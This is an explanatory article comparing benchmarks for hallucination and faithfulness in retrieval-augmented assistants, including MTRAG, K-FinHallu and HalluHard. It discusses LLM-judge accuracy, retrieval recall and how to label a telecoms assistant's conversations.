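Both MTRAG benchmarks also have a rule for scoring "I don't know" replies. A judge decides whether the reply is a claim of ignorance. If it is, it gets zero when the documents contain an answer and full marks when they don't. A reply that answers an unanswerable question also gets zero. Applied to CHARP, this rule would penalise the fine-tuned models' needless claims of ignorance, which FaithCritic does not penalise.

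These decisions may be harder for current judges than the rule suggests. In K-FinHallu, the benchmark for Korean financial chatbots, Cho and colleagues gave GPT-5 the conversation and the documents and asked it to classify replies. It recognised 90% of the needless refusals but only 35% of the refusals that were correct because the documents had no answer. GPT-5 apparently tended to treat any refusal as a fault.

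Cho and colleagues also count irrelevant replies as errors, even when the documents support them. In a yes-or-no test, GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant replies written by GPT-4o, which were clearly off topic, but only 41% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which used a nearby fact from the same document. For example, when a user asked when the monitoring of a change in fund rules would begin, Gemini's reply gave the date the rules took effect. The percentages are rough because there were only 77 irrelevant replies, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

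The older GPT-4o caught 100% and 76% of the same replies. However, its precision and recall on the whole test imply that it also flagged about 35% of the clean replies, compared with 11% for GPT-5. Its high detection rates for irrelevant replies may therefore be partly due to its flagging more replies overall.

An evaluator can use CHARP to check a new judge for both problems. For each of 100 hard examples, the evaluator should give the judge the reference reply and, separately, a reply that restates only the distracting fact, without labelling either as correct. Because the snippet supports both facts, a judge that passes the two kinds of reply equally often is not measuring fit. The share of reference replies it rejects is its false alarm rate.

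## Choosing test data for systems that retrieve their own sources

CHARP makes the conversation harder, but like FaithDial it supplies a single short, preselected snippet as the source. Many assistants instead search a collection of documents at every turn and answer from whatever the search returns. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it allows errors that FaithDial and HalluDial can't detect.

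### What one short snippet rules out

In both datasets, the system receives one snippet of English Wikipedia per turn, about 27 tokens long. The snippet is always the right one, because FaithDial's workers wrote the reference reply to fit it. The replies are also short, averaging about 21 tokens in FaithDial's test set and 34 words in HalluDial.

A system tested on FaithDial never searches for sources. Katsis and colleagues list FaithDial among the datasets with active retrieval because the source changes from turn to turn, but people did the searching when Wizard of Wikipedia was created.

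Suppose a customer asks a phone company's assistant how to cancel a contract. The assistant could make at least four errors that cannot occur with one correct snippet:

- It finds the cancellation terms of a different plan.
- It combines the notice period of one plan with the fee of another.
- It misses an exception that comes twenty pages after the rule.
- It cites a page that doesn't support its answer.

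A wrong plan is especially awkward because the reply can still be perfectly faithful to the passage the search returned. BEGIN also showed that word-overlap metrics are much less useful with longer sources.

The published scores are also old. No FaithDial or HalluDial scores seem to exist for replies from any model released in 2026. The tables by Luo and colleagues cover models from 2023 and 2024, and most FaithDial tables cover models at least as old. Builders who want to know how a current model does on either dataset will have to test it themselves.

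Newer benchmarks change these conditions in different ways. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark described below, supplies no sources and checks the ones the model cites.

| Benchmark | Source at each turn | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDial, HalluDial | One correct snippet of about 27 tokens | Wikipedia |
| MTRAG | The correct passages, or five search results of up to 512 tokens each | Wikipedia, a finance forum, government sites, technical documentation |
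| MTRAG-UN | Up to ten relevant passages, or five search results | The same, plus banking and telecoms |
| K-FinHallu | Ten passages of up to 1,000 tokens, chosen in advance | Korean finance |
| HalluHard | Whatever the model cites, from memory or the web | Law, research, medicine, coding |

### Finding the right passage

For MTRAG, Katsis and colleagues had annotators chat with a working retrieval system. After each question, the system fetched passages and drafted a reply, and the annotator corrected both before asking the next question. The annotators changed 92% of the replies. The 110 finished conversations each draw on an average of 16.9 different relevant passages.

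The researchers measured recall at five, which is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first five search results. Their best search system used a language model to rewrite each question so that it made sense alone. Its recall was 0.89 on the first question of a conversation and 0.47 on later ones. Pronouns and other references to earlier turns explain little of the drop, since recall was 0.48 on later questions that already made sense alone and 0.42 on those that did not.

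The annotators' method may explain more. They opened each conversation with a question from an existing dataset or one written from a chosen document, so a good match was likely to exist. They could then ask about anything related, and their instructions encouraged them to use varied passages. Real customers don't choose their first question this way, so 0.89 is probably optimistic.

Retrieval from company websites was harder still. For MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues collected pages from several banks and telecoms companies. Recall at five was 0.32 for banking and 0.39 for telecoms, compared with an average of 0.52 for the other subjects. They point to longer documents, dense links between pages, and near-identical pages from different companies, such as pages about checking accounts.

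Poor retrieval also changes what a faithfulness score means. Katsis and colleagues scored replies on the same 426 tasks, once with the correct passages and once with search results. One judge scored each reply's faithfulness to the passages, and other judges produced a second score by comparing the reply with the reference.

| Reply | Faithfulness, correct passages | Faithfulness, search results | Quality, correct passages | Quality, search results |
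|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference reply | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The reference replies scored lower on faithfulness with search results because the results often lacked the evidence for them, not because the replies were worse. In that setting, GPT-4o nearly matches the reference replies on faithfulness but is still far behind on quality. Faithfulness to the retrieved passages is therefore a poor measure of whether the customer got the right answer.

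### The 2026 contest results

The most recent results come from SemEval-2026, an annual language technology contest, where one task used this kind of data. According to the organisers' page, IBM's *MTRAGEval*, the task ranks systems by the harmonic mean of the two scores above and a third that mostly measures how closely the wording matches the reference and the passages. On the original MTRAG data, GPT-4o scores 0.60 with the correct passages and 0.53 with search results.

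When systems were given the passages, the winner among 26 teams, RaguTeam, scored 0.7827, compared with 0.6390 for the best baseline. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) describes how the team had seven language models write replies under two prompts and GPT-4o-mini pick one for each question. Katsis and colleagues' original metrics also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. If the contest did too, part of the gain may come from picking replies that GPT-4o-mini tends to rate highly, whether or not they are better.

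These scores are not percentages of correct replies. GPT-4o's wording score on MTRAG was 0.46 with the correct passages. Even with perfect marks on the other two measures, its total would have been

$$\frac{3}{1 + 1 + 1/0.46} \approx 0.72.$$

A system can lose more than a quarter of the marks just by phrasing correct answers differently.

### Simulated retrieval: K-FinHallu

K-FinHallu tests judges rather than assistants. Cho and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge can spot a bad reply when the passages are long and similar. They simulated retrieval so that the results would not depend on one particular search engine. The judge sees ten passages for each question, which include the correct one if the question is answerable and otherwise are all on a similar topic but lack the answer.

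GPT-4o generated the 202 underlying conversations from Korean financial documents. The planted errors are small edits, such as a changed interest rate, a dropped "only" or a similar but wrong financial term. The test set has 808 cases, half of them hallucinated.

Cho and colleagues also compared the judgments of the model that filtered their training data with those of four people. On 40 sampled items, the model agreed with them 77% of the time on the type of a planted error and 69% of the time on how natural it was. The researchers scored the models tested as detectors against the planted labels, so these figures don't measure how well those models detect errors.

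Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of those detectors that had no extra training. It caught 83.9% of the hallucinations, and 88.3% of its flags were correct. That precision depends on half the replies being hallucinated. In a field test of a deployed financial assistant, Cho and colleagues estimated that 21.9% of replies were hallucinated. At that rate, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a precision of about 68%.

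The 21.9% is uncertain. Human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 replies as errors of some kind. Experts inspected 434 of those and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, and the researchers applied that share to all 960. This assumes that none of the 1,305 unflagged replies contained a hallucination. If 5% of them did, the rate would be nearly 25%.

Simulation also omits intermediate cases that a real search may produce, such as half the answer or two versions of a policy that disagree. It either includes the correct passage or replaces it with passages that don't contain the answer.

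### Checking the citations: HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, give the model no source and require it to cite one for every factual claim. They argue that tests with a supplied text partly measure whether a model obeys the instruction to use only that text. This objection is fair if the aim is to study what models know, but obedience is a large part of what a company needs to measure if it wants its assistant to stick to the company's documents.

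The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. For the three subjects other than coding, the judge works as follows:

1. It extracts individual claims together with their citations.
2. It searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and decides after each round whether it has enough evidence.
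3. It downloads the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference exists as cited and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. When the judge cannot decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

For coding, the judge reads the whole reply and flags it if it contains an invented package, installation command or function.

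Two postgraduates checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten replies about research. The judge's results matched theirs on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the support verdicts, while the two people agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. On support verdicts, the match was 81.8% for SAFE, an older method that uses only search snippets, and 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search. The judge's lead over the OpenAI model is only three or four claims, so it could easily be due to chance.

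A third person reviewed 100 verdicts on legal claims and agreed with 94% of them on references and 86% on support. Fan and colleagues report no such check for medicine or coding, and no separate error rates for good and bad claims. Separate rates matter because most research claims in the benchmark are bad, so a judge that flagged every claim would also agree with people fairly often.

The models below date from August to December 2025, and several have newer successors. Lower rates are better.

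| Hallucination rate (%) | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 74.6 | 55.7 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
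| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 38.2 |

The average mixes two units because the coding rate is a share of replies and the others are shares of claims. It also can't be compared with a FaithDial rate, which is a share of replies. For example, if 30% of claims are bad and errors are independent, about 83% of replies with five claims contain at least one bad claim.

The rates include some very small faults. The judge rejected one reference because it gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The judge also counts a claim as unsupported if the source supports only part of it.

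Web search helped the models much more with finding real sources than with representing them accurately. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Among claims with a sound reference, the share that the source did not support, calculated from the published rates, fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. Part of the difference between the models may come from their choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open.

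In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes. In seven models, between 4% and 20% of the faulty references from the first turn reappeared later, so models do repeat mistakes, but this may not explain the whole rise. The follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details. In coding, where the questions tended to become narrower, the rate fell. Replacing the first reply with a corrected one and asking the same follow-ups would separate the two explanations.

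MTRAG can't show this effect, because every earlier reply in its conversations is one that an annotator has already corrected.

### A customer-service assistant

A telecoms company building an assistant that searches long tariff documents and contracts can use FaithDial as a simple first test of the model that writes the replies. If the model invents details when given one clear sentence, it is unlikely to do better with ten pages. The company can also use FaithDial to compare two prompts for the same model, or to check that an update hasn't made the model worse. HalluDial could serve the same purpose, but its licence excludes commercial use.

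The builder can conclude much less from a good result, because neither dataset involves a search or contains a tariff table, an expired offer or two nearly identical plans. MTRAG-UN's banking and telecoms conversations come closer and are worth running next, but they cover other companies' pages.

The rest requires labelled conversations from the assistant itself. Before launch, employees can play customers. *RAGAPHENE* (2025) describes the tool that MTRAG's annotators used to create conversations this way. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) sets out the steps for each turn, which include editing the reply and labelling whether the question is answerable. But when the goal is to measure the assistant, employees should leave its earlier replies unedited so that its mistakes can carry over as they would in real use. After launch, the builder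 can randomly select conversations and label one random turn from each, which keeps the labels independent.

Suppose people label 300 such turns (the numbers here are invented). For each turn, they record whether the company's documents contain the answer, whether the search found it, and whether the reply was good. A good reply gives a correct, supported answer or, if the documents don't contain one, says that they don't.

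| Situation | Turns | Good replies | Bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found the answer | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| The search missed the answer | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| The documents had no answer | 60 | 45 | 15 |

The assistant failed in 93 of 300 turns, or 31%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. When it had the right passage, which is the situation FaithDial mostly tests, it failed in only 10% of turns. Nearly two thirds of the failures began when the system missed the right passage, so a more faithful model would still leave most of these customers without an answer. It might help, though, by saying it doesn't know in some cases where the current model gives a wrong answer.

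To find out how much a better search would help, the builder can rerun the 60 missed turns with the correct passages supplied by hand. The builder can also use the labelled turns to validate a judge for routine monitoring, provided the judge is given the same passages as the assistant.

The labels should also record whether each cited page supports its claim, and whether the document was current and applied to that customer's plan. In Cho and colleagues' field test, the assessors counted outdated documents as a separate error from hallucination. A reply can faithfully quote last year's price from a retrieved document and still give the customer the wrong price.
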